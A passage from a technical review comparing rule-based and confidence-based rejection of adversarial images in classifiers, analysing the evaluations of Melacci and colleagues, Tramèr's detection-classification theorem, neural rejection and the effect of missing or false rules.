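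By contrast, each species is the conclusion of only one if-then rule, which has a weight of 1. An attack that changed the output from albatross to ostrich with high confidence, but left every trait unchanged, would add about 0.9 for the broken albatross rule and 0.2 for the "exactly one" rule. If τ were above 1.1 and the other rules added almost nothing, the input would be accepted as an ostrich even though its traits still described an albatross. The published totals don't separate this effect from pairing, but a designer can separate them by recording the penalty for each rule during the test. If the "exactly one" rule causes most refusals, the system is mainly detecting uncertain outputs, and knowledge about animals contributes little.

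### What should count as a correct answer

Melacci and colleagues counted a refusal as an error if the image was unaltered and as correct if it was altered, even if the classifier would have labelled the altered image correctly.

The Square attack hardly worked, and TL without the check still labelled 96.6% of the altered images correctly in the white-box test. With the check, its accuracy was 91.8% on clean images and 100.0% on images altered by Square. Much of this apparent improvement under attack comes from the change in scoring.

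This convention may suit a security team that wants to stop tampering whether or not it worked, but it rewards refusal too much, since refusing every input would score 100%. It also does not penalize refusing an image with a harmless change, although legitimate users often send images slightly altered by compression or resizing.

It is more informative to report three rates together. The rate of undetected errors is the share of altered images that the system accepts and gets wrong. The rate of harmless changes refused covers altered images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The false rejection rate covers unaltered images. The table applies them to TL under the black-box MKA, as shares of all the altered or unaltered images:

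| Measure | No check | Rule check | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the study's scoring | 45.3% | 85.6% | 100% |
| Undetected errors | 54.7% | 14.4% | 0% |
| Harmless changes refused | 0% | Not reported, at most 45.3% | 45.3% |
| Unaltered images refused | 0% | 7.2–8.2% | 100% |

The first two rows alone make refusing everything look like the best policy, and the last two show what it costs.

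*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a definition that designers can use if they need a single number. A system handles an image robustly only if it accepts the original and labels it correctly, and also refuses or correctly labels every altered version within the budget. A system that refuses everything scores 0%, because it also refuses the originals.

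We estimate that the robust accuracy of FT+C on ANIMALS against the white-box MKA is between 53.9% and 60.7%. With the check, FT+C refused or mislabelled 6.8% of clean images, and the attack got a wrong answer past the check on 39.3% of altered images. If no photograph is in both groups, the failures total 46.1%, which leaves 53.9%. If the groups overlap as much as possible, the failures total 39.3%, which leaves 60.7%.

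### How strong the rule-aware attack was

All these figures depend on how well the attack searched. If an attack fails, either no harmful change exists within the budget or the attack did not find one.

MKA was the only white-box attack in the study that used the rules, and it ran for 50 iterations. For TL, accuracy with the check was 49.8% under MKA and 43.3% under APGD-CE, which ignores the rules. For FT, the figures were 39.3% and 36.8%. MKA lowered accuracy less despite using the rules, so it must have missed some changes that would have worked. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that APGD-CE has the more advanced search, with several restarts and an adaptive step size.

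Their choice of α may also have weakened the attack. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the lowest value of MKA's objective. The violation score is never negative, so a smaller α tends to lower the objective whether or not more images get past the check. Choosing α by the number of wrong answers accepted would have been a harder test.

The researchers attacked each trained model twice and averaged the results, but an attacker would keep whichever attempt or type of attack worked. A stricter evaluation counts an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it. For FT+C on ANIMALS, the white-box MKA caused undetected errors on 39.3% of the images and APGD-CE on 33.4%. Accuracy against the pair would be 60.7% if their successes overlapped as much as possible and 27.3% if they didn't overlap at all. We can't tell from the separate averages which figure is closer to the truth.

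The white-box figures are therefore upper limits on how much the check protected these models at these budgets. It is unclear whether anyone repeated the tests with a stronger rule-aware attack in 2025 or 2026.

### Attacks that keep the labels consistent

The check relies on the side effects of changing a label. In *Multi-concept adversarial attacks*, Belavadi, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2021) measured such side effects on photographs of faces. When they attacked a classifier that predicts gender, the accuracy of a separate classifier that detects glasses fell from 98.69% to 88.42%. They then showed that an attacker can change chosen answers while leaving the others largely intact. They aimed to protect privacy, for example by hiding sensitive traits from automatic profiling, and did not test a rule-based defence.

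Later research on multi-label attacks went further and made the wrong labels fit together. Mahmood and Elhamifar tested such an attack on three classifiers and measured how often it changed the chosen label while keeping the predictions consistent with a hierarchy of classes. They had full access to each model. The table gives their results for attacks on one label:

| Collection | Classifier | Ordinary attack: successful and consistent (%) | Label-consistent attack: successful and consistent (%) |
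|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC | ML-GCN | 75.5 | 99.4 |
| PASCAL-VOC | ASL | 52.8 | 98.8 |
| PASCAL-VOC | ML-Decoder | 66.2 | 96.2 |
| NUS-WIDE | ML-GCN | 43.5 | 95.8 |
| NUS-WIDE | ASL | 50.0 | 96.1 |
| NUS-WIDE | ML-Decoder | 56.4 | 84.9 |

The results for the ordinary attack also suggest that simple rules are a weak defense. Although this attack took no account of the hierarchy, it produced wrong answers that were consistent with the hierarchy on 43.5% to 75.5% of the images. A check that used only such a hierarchy would have missed these errors. This fits the weak results on CIFAR-100, where the rules also describe a simple hierarchy.

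Mahmood and Elhamifar cite the work on knowledge-based rejection but did not attack that system. They judged consistency by their own yes-or-no measure. The violation score also rises when the classifier is uncertain, so an image that passes their measure could still score above τ. The rules for ANIMALS also cover combinations of traits, which may be harder to keep consistent than a hierarchy. Still, their results undermine the claim that an attacker with full access can rarely produce a coherent set of wrong labels.

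### What reliable rejection would imply

Tramèr proves that labelling an altered image correctly is closer in difficulty to refusing it than it seems. Any system that can refuse inputs and is robust to all changes up to ε can be converted into a classifier that never refuses and is robust to all changes up to ε/2.

The construction is short. Suppose the system handles a photograph robustly up to ε, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most ε/2:

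1. If the system accepts the altered photograph, use its label, which must be correct.
2. If the system refuses it, search all images within ε/2 of the altered photograph for one that the system accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within ε/2 and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the system must label it correctly. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

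The resulting classifier is far too slow to use, because searching all the images around an input is not feasible for a neural network. But it needs no more training data than the original system, and Tramèr argues that lack of data, more than lack of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers at present. If so, a very good detector would imply a breakthrough in classification as well. Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 yields a slow detector that is robust up to ε. Ignoring computation time, the option to refuse an input therefore about doubles the size of the perturbations a system can withstand.

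Tramèr used this to check whether the claims for 14 published detectors were plausible, and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known one. For example, a 2019 detector claimed what was, by his estimate, a robust accuracy of at least 75% on small colour images with an L2 budget of 2.9. That implies a classifier with at least 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known result was 30%. The main cause was weak testing. Most of the papers showed that a detector caught certain fixed attacks and concluded that it would catch every attack.

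Knowledge-based rejection was not among the 14, but the same reasoning applies to its choice of species on ANIMALS. If the white-box MKA had found every harmful change, the estimate of at least 53.9% for FT+C would imply a slow classifier with at least that accuracy for changes up to 0.25. That is plausible, because in Tramèr's comparison an existing ImageNet classifier reached 54% with a budget of 0.5, and ImageNet has a thousand classes while ANIMALS has only seven species.

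If the black-box results held against all attacks, FT+C's 1.7% undetected errors and 6.8% clean failures would leave a robust accuracy of at least 91.5%. The white-box test rules this out, since it leaves at most 60.7%. The theorem implies that rules can't make detection easy while robust classification stays hard, unless the slow search turns out to be what robust classifiers have lacked. It doesn't show that rules are useless or that the 60.7% figure is wrong.

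### Whether attackers will know the rules

Melacci and colleagues respond to the weaker white-box results by arguing that attackers often won't have the rules. This argument is hard to apply to their own experiments, because anyone who knows which classes a system predicts could quickly write down many of the same rules. The ANIMALS rules come from a 1986 textbook on the programming language Lisp, the groups in CIFAR-100 are part of the public collection, and the PASCAL-Part rules list which parts belong to which objects. For their attack, Mahmood and Elhamifar took relationships between classes from WordNet, a public database of English words, and from the published hierarchy of another image collection.

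An attacker doesn't need the exact list of rules. The system rejects an image only if its total penalty exceeds τ, so an attacker can break a rule they failed to guess and still get through if the other penalties are low. The defender also can't replace a leaked rule the way a company replaces a leaked password, because the rule states a fact, such as that cats are animals.

Specialised rules and hidden auxiliary classes are harder to guess, but a former employee or a stolen file could still reveal them.

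The experiments don't measure how much secrecy is worth, because the two MKA tests differ in two ways. The white-box attacker knows both the network's weights and the rules, and the black-box attacker knows neither. Adding APGD-CE separates the two partly. The table shows accuracy with the check on ANIMALS:

| What the attacker has | TL (%) | FT+C (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither weights nor rules: MKA | 85.6 | 98.3 |
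| Neither weights nor rules: APGD-CE | 53.7 | 82.2 |
| Weights but not rules: APGD-CE | 43.3 | 66.6 |
| Weights and rules: MKA | 49.8 | 60.7 |
| Rules but not weights | Not tested | Not tested |

For TL, the most damaging attack didn't use the rules, so keeping them secret would not have stopped it. For FT+C, the attack that used the rules did 5.9 points more damage than the best one that ignored them. The choice of attack often mattered more than whether it used the rules. When the attacker had access to neither the weights nor the rules, replacing MKA with APGD-CE lowered TL's accuracy by 31.9 points and FT+C's by 16.1.

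The untested case is probably the most realistic one for a public photo service, where outsiders can't see the network but can guess rules such as "cats are animals". A designer can test it by running a rule-aware attack on a substitute network and trying the resulting inputs on the target. Until someone does this for a given system, planning with the white-box figures is safer than counting on the rules staying secret.

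## Comparing rule-based with confidence-based rejection

Confidence-based rejection needs neither rules nor auxiliary classes, so it takes less work to set up, and an attacker has no rules to guess. Rule-based rejection is worth the extra work only if it catches attacks that a confidence check misses or refuses fewer legitimate inputs. Melacci and colleagues ran the same attacks against their rule-based check and against neural rejection (NR), a confidence-based method. On classifiers trained without the rules, the two methods did about equally well on average. Classifiers that used the rules in both training and rejection usually did better than NR, but much of that advantage came from the training rather than the check.

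### The highest-softmax baseline

The simplest confidence check rejects an input if its highest softmax score is below a cut-off. The designer can set the cut-off in the same way as τ, except that low scores are now suspicious.

With two classes, the highest softmax score depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. A gap of 0 gives 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 5 gives 0.99. If an attack stops as soon as the label changes, the gap is still small, so a cut-off of 0.9 rejects the image. If the attack continues until the gap is 5, the image passes.

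Softmax can also give a fairly high score when all the raw scores are low, as in the earlier table of two photographs. A multi-label classifier can avoid this by using its highest sigmoid score instead, but that score doesn't reveal a tie between classes. An image that scores 0.9 for both "cheetah" and "tiger" passes a sigmoid cut-off of 0.8, while its highest softmax score is at most 0.5.

Melacci and colleagues cite confidence-based rejection as a motivation for their own rule but did not test a simple confidence cut-off, so their results can't show how many of the same attacks one would have caught.

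### Neural rejection

NR replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that compares each new input with stored training examples. Melis and others proposed NR in 2017 in a study of attacks on a humanoid robot's vision system. *FADER* (Crecchi, Melis and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to open-set recognition, in which a classifier must also handle inputs that belong to none of its classes.

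The SVM doesn't compare the pixels directly. It uses the output of the network's last hidden layer, a list of numbers z that represents the image. The score for each class is

score = Σ αᵢ × exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) + b

Here the zᵢ are the stored examples, ‖z − zᵢ‖ is the distance from the new input to each of them, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. The weights are positive for examples of the class and negative for examples of other classes. γ controls how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. With γ at 0.01, a value that Sotgiu used, the exponential term is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 10 and 0.02 at distance 20.

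When an input is far from all the stored examples, every exponential term is close to zero, and each class score is close to its constant b. NR rejects an input unless its highest class score is above the cut-off. NR's scores fall as an input moves away from the training data, whereas an ordinary ReLU network can become more confident.

NR protects only against altered images whose representations look unusual. Sotgiu warns that even a small change to an image can make its last-layer representation indistinguishable from that of a real member of the wrong class. The SVM then gives the wrong class a high score because many stored examples of that class are nearby.

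### Deep neural rejection

Deep neural rejection (DNR) also checks earlier layers of the network, where an altered image may still look unusual. Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues introduced it in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2019). A separate SVM classifies the image using the output of each chosen layer. With three layers and ten classes, this produces 30 scores. Another SVM combines them into one final score per class, and the system rejects the image if the highest final score is not above the cut-off.

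The combining SVM has to learn from scores that the other SVMs give to images they did not train on, because their scores for their own training images would be unrealistically good. Sotgiu therefore produced these scores by three-fold cross-validation, the method described earlier for choosing λ.

Sotgiu tested NR and DNR with an attack designed to avoid rejection. The attack lowers the score of the correct class and raises the score of the strongest wrong class. Raising that score also gets the input past the cut-off, because NR and DNR accept any input with a high enough class score.

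The table shows accuracy against two versions of this attack, one with a fixed step size and one that tries several step sizes and keeps the best. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs and ImageNet10 contains larger ones, each in ten classes. The attack could change an image by at most 1.5, 0.2 and 1.0 respectively, measured in the L2 norm. NR and DNR each had a false rejection rate of 10%, and rejecting an altered image counted as correct.

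| Defence | MNIST, fixed (%) | MNIST, variable (%) | CIFAR-10, fixed (%) | CIFAR-10, variable (%) | ImageNet10, fixed (%) | ImageNet10, variable (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 24 | 23 |
| NR | 82 | 60 | 43 | 46 | 43 | 41 |
| DNR | 100 | 71 | 95 | 53 | 58 | 55 |

DNR seemed highly robust on CIFAR-10 until the attack could vary its step size, which reduced accuracy from 95% to 53%. Sotgiu found that the fixed-step attack often got stuck in regions where the system rejects every input and the gradient is close to zero. The gradient is so small there because the exponential term in the SVM's formula flattens out at large distances. With γ at 0.01, the term changes about 1,000 times more slowly at a distance of 30 than at 10, so the attack has very little information about which way to move. A larger step can move it out of the flat region.

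If we take the lower figure in each pair, DNR was 10 to 14 points more accurate than NR. Compared with no defence, NR improved accuracy by only 5 points on CIFAR-10 but by 40 points on MNIST. Sotgiu concludes that all the defences in the thesis, including the rule check, help against a fully informed attacker only when the changes to the input are small.

These experiments can't show how well confidence-based detectors from 2025 and 2026 withstand attacks designed for them. These detectors may use different scores, and the CIFAR-10 results show how misleading a poorly chosen attack can be. The 2026 news-topic tests by Yao and colleagues, described earlier, at least show that a simple confidence cut-off still misses many attacks on newer models.

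### Computing costs

NR and DNR have to store many training examples and compare each input with them. Sotgiu measured the cost for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| System | Stored examples | Memory for them | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| NR | About 5,300 | 22 MB | 2.6 |
| NR with FADER | 100 | 0.4 MB | 1.3 |
| DNR | About 25,600 | 311 MB | 16.9 |
| DNR with FADER | 1,000 | 22 MB | 4.9 |

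FADER replaces each SVM with a small network that learns a fixed number of reference points instead of storing training examples. This greatly reduced the computation and usually kept similar protection, although DNR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the variable-step attack fell from 53% to 45%. The times also depend on the hardware, because the image network ran on a graphics card and the detectors on an ordinary processor.

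The rule check takes much less computation than NR, but it needs rules and auxiliary classes, so NR is usually easier to add to an existing single-label classifier. If a multi-label classifier already predicts every class in the rules, the rule check is probably easier to add.

### Results of the direct comparison

Melacci and colleagues compared the rule check with NR but not with DNR. The table gives the accuracy on altered images for some of their tests. They paired NR only with TL and FT, the networks trained without the rules.

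| Test | TL, rules (%) | TL, NR (%) | FT, rules (%) | FT, NR (%) | FT+C, rules (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, black-box MKA | 85.6 | 98.0 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 98.3 |
| ANIMALS, black-box APGD-CE | 53.7 | 71.7 | 66.9 | 79.2 | 82.2 |
| ANIMALS, white-box MKA | 49.8 | 55.5 | 39.3 | 37.3 | 60.7 |
| ANIMALS, white-box APGD-CE | 43.3 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100, black-box MKA | 27.6 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
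| CIFAR-100, white-box MKA | 26.9 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 36.5 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-100, white-box APGD-T | 34.3 | 24.5 | 42.0 | 30.4 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR-100, white-box FAB-T | 34.4 | 39.6 | 41.1 | 50.9 | 44.6 |

FT+C with the rule check beat FT with NR in 19 of the 20 tests. The exception was white-box FAB-T on CIFAR-100, where FT with NR led by 6.3 points. The comparison changes both the network and the detector, so the advantage can't be credited to the rule check alone.

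The next table averages the results over all five attacks in both the black-box and white-box settings. The lowest of the ten results is in brackets, because an attacker would choose the attack that works best.

| Collection and network | Rules, ordinary network (%) | NR, ordinary network (%) | Rules, knowledge-trained network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANIMALS, TL | 82.8 (43.3) | 87.9 (55.5) | 84.8 (47.8) |
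| ANIMALS, FT | 82.0 (36.8) | 82.7 (37.3) | 90.5 (60.7) |
| CIFAR-100, TL | 39.7 (26.9) | 42.1 (24.5) | 44.9 (31.8) |
| CIFAR-100, FT | 51.7 (31.1) | 49.9 (30.4) | 54.0 (37.6) |

On the ordinary networks, NR averaged 65.7% and the rule check 64.1%, which agrees with Melacci and colleagues' conclusion that the two were comparable on average. Training with the rules put the rule check ahead in three of the four rows, but NR still did better with TL on ANIMALS.

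### How much of the lead came from training

A closer look at FT on ANIMALS helps separate the effect of the check from that of the training:

| Attack | FT, no check (%) | FT, rules (%) | FT, NR (%) | FT+C, no check (%) | FT+C, rules (%) | FT+C, NR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box APGD-CE | 21.9 | 36.8 | 38.3 | 51.1 | 66.6 | Not tested |
| White-box MKA | 25.6 | 39.3 | 37.3 | 31.7 | 60.7 | Not tested |
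| Black-box MKA | 51.2 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 76.7 | 98.3 | Not tested |

Against white-box APGD-CE, FT+C scored 51.1% without rejecting any inputs, higher than FT's 38.3% with NR. Adding the rule check raised either network's score by about 15 points. The 28.3-point lead of FT+C with rules over FT with NR therefore came from the training, which made the classifier harder to fool.

Against white-box MKA, by contrast, the training helped mostly by making the check more effective. The check added 29.0 points on FT+C, compared with 13.7 on FT.

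NR might also benefit from training with the rules. In the FT models, training can change the features the SVM receives, which might make the classes easier to separate. The last column would show whether NR protects FT+C as well as the rule check does.

### Different false rejection rates

The rule check refused more legitimate images than NR did. On unaltered ANIMALS images, TL was 99.2% accurate with NR and 91.8% accurate with the rule check. NR therefore refused at most 0.8% of these images, while the rule check refused at least 7.2%.

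This difference favours the rule check in the tests under attack. A stricter cut-off would make NR refuse some altered images that it now accepts. The study counts each of these refusals as correct, so NR's accuracy under attack could rise but not fall. NR already beat the rule check in all four tests of TL with MKA and APGD-CE on ANIMALS, and equal false rejection rates could only increase that lead.

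For FT, NR rejected at most 1.4% of clean ANIMALS images, while the rule check rejected at least 5.9%. A stricter cut-off for NR might therefore reduce FT+C's lead as well. Melacci and colleagues acknowledge that their check rejected more clean images than NR did, but they don't give NR's cut-off or compare the methods at equal rejection rates on clean images.

As on ANIMALS, extra refusals raised scores under the weak Square attack on CIFAR-100. FT with the rule check scored about 66% in both Square tests, compared with 57.4% on unaltered images. Without those tests, the rule check's average lead over NR for FT on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 1.9 points to 0.5. For TL, NR's lead grows from 2.4 points to 5.6.

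### Whether the attacks were adapted to neural rejection

The white-box MKA includes a term for avoiding the rule check. Melacci and colleagues don't describe a corresponding attack for NR, or say whether the white-box attacks calculated their gradients through the SVM.

The scores APGD-CE used matter because an attack on NR may not need a separate term for avoiding rejection. If APGD-CE used the SVM's scores, raising the score of a wrong class would also have helped the image get past the cut-off, so the attack would have been fairly well adapted to NR. If it used the original network's last layer, it was a transfer attack, and NR's white-box results are probably too high.

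Even an attack through the SVM could have been too weak. In Sotgiu's tests, attacking with a better step size lowered NR's accuracy on MNIST by 22 points, more than any gap in the comparison between NR and the rule check on the same ordinary network. APGD-CE adapts its step size, so it may have avoided some of this problem, but MKA's search was less advanced.

Melacci and colleagues also don't explain which labels they used to train the SVM. The other classifiers were trained with only about 3% of the ANIMALS training labels, so NR would have an advantage if its SVM was trained with more.

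### Why attacks near the boundary fail

Both methods caught nearly all the errors that FAB-T caused on ANIMALS. In the white-box test, TL's accuracy was 100.0% with the rule check and 99.6% with NR. FAB-T stops just past the boundary between two species, where the classifier's confidence is low.

The rule check can reject such an image even if its labels don't contradict each other, because the product t-norm and the heavily weighted "exactly one species" rule both penalise uncertain outputs.

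NR rejects the image for a related reason. Near the boundary, the image's representation lies between the stored examples of the two species. The positive and negative terms in each class score partly cancel, so neither species gets a high score. The softmax baseline should also work well here, because a near-tie keeps its highest score close to or below 0.5.

Melacci and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it fits other research on small perturbations. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) also describes minimally altered inputs as lying near a decision boundary. Its method attacks such an input again until the label changes, which often restores the original label. Some earlier detectors reviewed in the paper use the same property to decide whether to reject an input. One of them, Attack as Defense, counts the steps a new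 attack takes to change the label and treats the input as suspicious if it takes only a few.

Morimoto and colleagues expect more difficulty with black-box attacks that leave the input further from the classifier's decision boundary. Such attacks would also be a problem for any detector that relies mainly on the classifier's uncertainty.

On CIFAR-100, the rule check caught only about 20% of the errors that white-box FAB-T caused on FT. Because τ is higher on that dataset, an uncertain output alone often doesn't trigger a rejection. NR reached 50.9% accuracy there, compared with 41.1% for the rule check.

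### Confidence and consistency

A prediction can be confident or uncertain, and either kind can be coherent or contradictory. The toy classifier from earlier gives an example of each combination. Its outputs are listed in the order cat, animal, motorbike, vehicle, and every rule has a weight of 1.

| Prediction | Outputs | Highest score | Violation score | Highest-score check, cut-off 0.8 | Rule check, τ = 0.8 |
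|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and coherent | 0.95, 0.97, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.078 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Confident and contradictory | 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.975 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Hesitant and coherent | 0.30, 0.30, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.708 | Refuses | Accepts |
| Hesitant and contradictory | 0.60, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.857 | Refuses | Refuses |

The rule check has its clearest advantage when a prediction is confident and contradictory, because the confidence check accepts it.

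The confidence check rejects a low-confidence prediction even if it is consistent with the domain knowledge. Whether the rule check also rejects it depends on τ and the t-norm.

An error that is both confident and coherent passes both checks in the table, but NR can still catch it if the image's representation is unlike those of the training images. APGD-CE produced many confident, coherent errors on ANIMALS, which may explain why NR outperformed the rule check on TL by 15.2 points in the white-box test and 18.0 in the black-box test. But NR has no general advantage against confident attacks, since its white-box lead on FT was only 1.5 points.

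NR doesn't fit neatly into the table because it measures similarity to stored examples rather than consistency between labels. It may reject an image whose confidently predicted labels break the rules, but only if the attack also gives the image an unusual representation.

### Combining the two checks

Since the checks measure different things, a system could use both and reject an input when either one flags it. Melacci and colleagues say their check can complement other defences, but they did not combine it with NR.

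As with separate thresholds for each rule, the false rejections of the two checks add up, except where they overlap. Suppose each check rejects 60 of 1,000 legitimate photographs, and 20 of those photographs are rejected by both. The combined system rejects 60 + 60 − 20 = 100 photographs, so with this overlap each check can have a false rejection rate of 6% while the overall rate stays at 10%.

The designer can also combine the scores directly. The system calculates a p-value for the violation score and another for NR's highest class score, then keeps the smaller one. The designer uses another set of legitimate images to choose the threshold for this value that gives the desired false rejection rate. A threshold of 0.1 would reject too many legitimate images, because either p-value could cause a rejection.

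Rejecting an input only when it fails both the rule-based and the confidence-based check would cause fewer false alarms. But an attacker would then need to pass only one of the checks, so this approach would be a poor choice against deliberate attacks.

Using both checks may help less than it seems against an attacker who knows about them. Suppose an attacker alters an image of an albatross so that its last-layer representation nearly matches that of a real ostrich. NR accepts the image because this representation is close to those of stored ostrich examples. The original network calculates the scores for traits such as "long legs" and "good flier" from the same representation, so these scores will also be close to the real ostrich's. If the real ostrich passes the rule check, the altered albatross probably will too.

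However, an input with coherent labels can still have an abnormal representation, because many different representations can produce similar class scores. NR may reject some of these inputs, so adding NR to the rule check may help more than adding the rule check to an NR system with a strict cut-off. The rules could contribute more if separate networks predicted the auxiliary classes. DNR could also make the attack harder by checking earlier layers.

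### A fairer experiment

A fair comparison would test each detector on the same networks. Researchers would train FT and FT+C with the same images and labels, then test both networks without a check and with the softmax baseline, NR, DNR, the rule check or a combined detector. NR and DNR would use only the labels available to the other systems. This would provide the missing results for NR on FT+C and separate the benefits of the training from those of the check.

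The researcher would tune every detector to reject the same share of held-out legitimate images, then measure the actual share rejected on a separate set of unaltered test images. They would repeat this at several rates, for example 1%, 5% and 10%, because one method may work better when false rejections must be rare and another when the designer can tolerate more of them.

Each detector also needs an attack designed to avoid it:

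| Detector | What the attack should do |
|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Raise a wrong class's score well above all the others |
| NR | Raise a wrong class's SVM score, with gradients calculated through the SVM |
| DNR | Do the same through all the layer SVMs and the combining SVM |
| Rule check | Produce a wrong species while keeping the violation score below τ |
| Combined detector | Produce a wrong species that passes both checks |

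All the attacks should have similar computing time, several random starting points and adjustable step sizes. The researcher should also try every attack on every detector, and count an image as a failure for a detector if any attack gets a wrong answer past it.

Very large budgets are a useful test of the attacks themselves. An attacker who can change an image without limit could replace it with a real picture of another species, which any detector should usually accept. If the measured accuracy stays high even then, the attack has probably got stuck. Sotgiu's 100% result for DNR on MNIST under the fixed-step attack should raise a similar suspicion, since DNR's accuracy on unaltered digits was only 96.1%.

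The researcher should report undetected errors and refusals separately and compare the detectors image by image. With 1,243 test images, an accuracy near 50% in a single run has a margin of error of about 2.8 points, larger than the 2.0-point difference between the rule check and NR for FT under white-box MKA. Per-image results would also show how many errors the rule check catches that NR misses on the same network. If it catches very few such errors, the designer could keep the rules for training and use NR to decide which inputs to refuse.

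## What missing, false or weak rules do

The rules in the tests described so far were correct for their image collections, but a designer who writes rules for a new application may leave some out, get some wrong or word some too loosely. The ANIMALS rule that a white ungulate (hoofed animal) with black stripes is a zebra shows how each fault affects the violation score.

Suppose all three traits score 0.95 on a genuine photograph of a zebra, "zebra" scores 0.95 and "tiger" scores 0.03. An attacker alters the photograph until "zebra" scores 0.05 and "tiger" scores 0.95, while the traits keep their scores. The penalties are:

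| Version of the rule | Genuine zebra | Zebra altered into a "tiger" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: it is a zebra | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Missing | 0 | 0 |
| False: it is a tiger | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Loosened: it is a zebra or a tiger | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The false rule is worse than no rule, because it penalises the genuine photograph and hardly penalises the attack. The loosened rule is true of every zebra and causes no false alarms, but it doesn't help detect this attack. It would still detect a zebra photograph altered to be classified as a giraffe, with a penalty of about 0.79.

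### Removing rules

Melacci and colleagues tested incomplete knowledge by removing rules from the ANIMALS set. Of its 16 if-then rules, seven mention mammals, five mention birds and four mention neither. The researchers compared four sets:

| Rule set | If-then rules left |
|---|---|
| No rules that mention mammals or birds | 4 |
| No rules that mention mammals | 9 |
| No rules that mention birds | 11 |
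| All rules | 16 |

The researchers retrained FT and FT+C for each rule set and attacked them with MKA, their multi-label attack, at a budget of 0.5. Against the black-box attack, the check worked better with larger rule sets, and even the smallest set made the classifiers more robust. They plotted these results without giving exact figures.

Besides its four if-then rules, the smallest set presumably contains the "exactly one species" rule, which mentions neither mammals nor birds and so would have stayed in every set. With its weight of 10, this rule would account for at least two-thirds of the set's highest possible violation score. It also penalises near-ties between species, so the result doesn't show that four facts about animals are enough to protect a classifier.

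The sets also differ in which species they cover. The four remaining rules identify cheetahs, tigers, giraffes and zebras. Without the bird rules, an attack that turns an albatross into an ostrich can't break any if-then rule. Removing the mammal rules still leaves all seven species with their rules, because the rules for the four mammal species refer to carnivores and ungulates rather than to mammals. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having more rules from the effect of covering more species. Removing rules at random, many times, would separate them better.

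Against the white-box attack, accuracy varied between rule sets with no clear trend. Melacci and colleagues expected this, because the attacker knows whichever rules the system uses and can adapt to them.

### Adding false rules

In a second experiment, Melacci and colleagues damaged the ANIMALS rules in three ways:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Four rules altered | "Whatever has feathers is a bird" became "whatever has feathers is a mammal" |
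| Four false rules added | "Whatever flies is a mammal" |
| Four conclusions loosened | "Zebra" became "zebra or tiger" |

They used each damaged set both to run the check and to train FT+C. In the black-box test, the check still improved accuracy considerably with all three sets, though slightly less than with the correct rules. Adding false rules lowered accuracy more than altering existing ones, and loosening the conclusions lowered it most, both with and without the check.

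The loosened rules did the most harm, which is surprising because they are all true. Melacci and colleagues point out that all four are about main classes. Only two of the four altered rules and two of the four added ones are. MKA attacks the main classes, so the loosened set lost protection where the attack was aimed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a loose rule is generally worse than a false one.

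Loosened rules can also misguide training. On an unlabelled zebra photograph, the correct rule raises the score for "zebra", while the loosened rule raises the scores for both "zebra" and "tiger", equally if they start out equal. This may be why FT+C became less accurate even without the check.

One added rule was that anything white with black stripes is a penguin. The correct zebra rule was still there, so a zebra with the traits in both rules had to be classified as both a zebra and a penguin, but a third rule allowed only one species. No prediction with those traits could satisfy all three rules.

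### Why the check survived a few false rules

Melacci and colleagues explain that the check combines the violations of all the rules, so the correct rules partly compensate for the false ones. In the altered set, the four false rules can add at most 4 to the violation score, which has a maximum of 27. A false rule may also add the same penalty before and after an attack. If an ostrich has feathers and isn't labelled a mammal, the false feather rule adds about 0.94 to its violation score. If the attack changes only the species, that penalty stays the same, so the score rises by as much as it would have without the false rule.

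The false feather rule then does harm because birds and mammals share the same threshold, τ. Suppose ANIMALS has the same number of images of each species, so that three-sevenths of the images show birds, and all the other penalties are small. The rule gives every bird a higher violation score than almost any mammal, so a threshold that rejects 10% of legitimate images rejects about 23% of the birds and hardly any mammals. This threshold is also above 0.9, so an altered cheetah with a violation score of 0.73 would pass.

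If a false rule adds a large penalty to only a few legitimate inputs, say 5%, the system refuses most of them and τ rises only a little. A designer may notice the high refusal rate for that kind of input. When a false rule applies to many inputs, the overall refusal rate looks normal, but more attacks get through.

With all three damaged rule sets, the check worked better on FT than on FT+C, while with the correct rules it worked better on FT+C. Melacci and colleagues suggest that a check based on partly false rules may work better on a classifier that hasn't already learned from those rules. FT+C may have learned to satisfy the false feather rule by labelling birds as mammals, and the check can't detect these mistakes because they satisfy the rule. If a designer doubts some rules, it is safer to leave them out of training and use them only in the check, if at all.

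The white-box attack reduced accuracy by similar amounts whether the rules were correct or not.

### Why a hierarchy protects less

The check worked much worse on CIFAR-100 than on ANIMALS, even though CIFAR-100 has many more rules and all of them are true. The rules are also strict, since only 100 of the 2¹²⁰ ways to assign the 120 labels break none of them. Each of those 100 combines one main class with its group.

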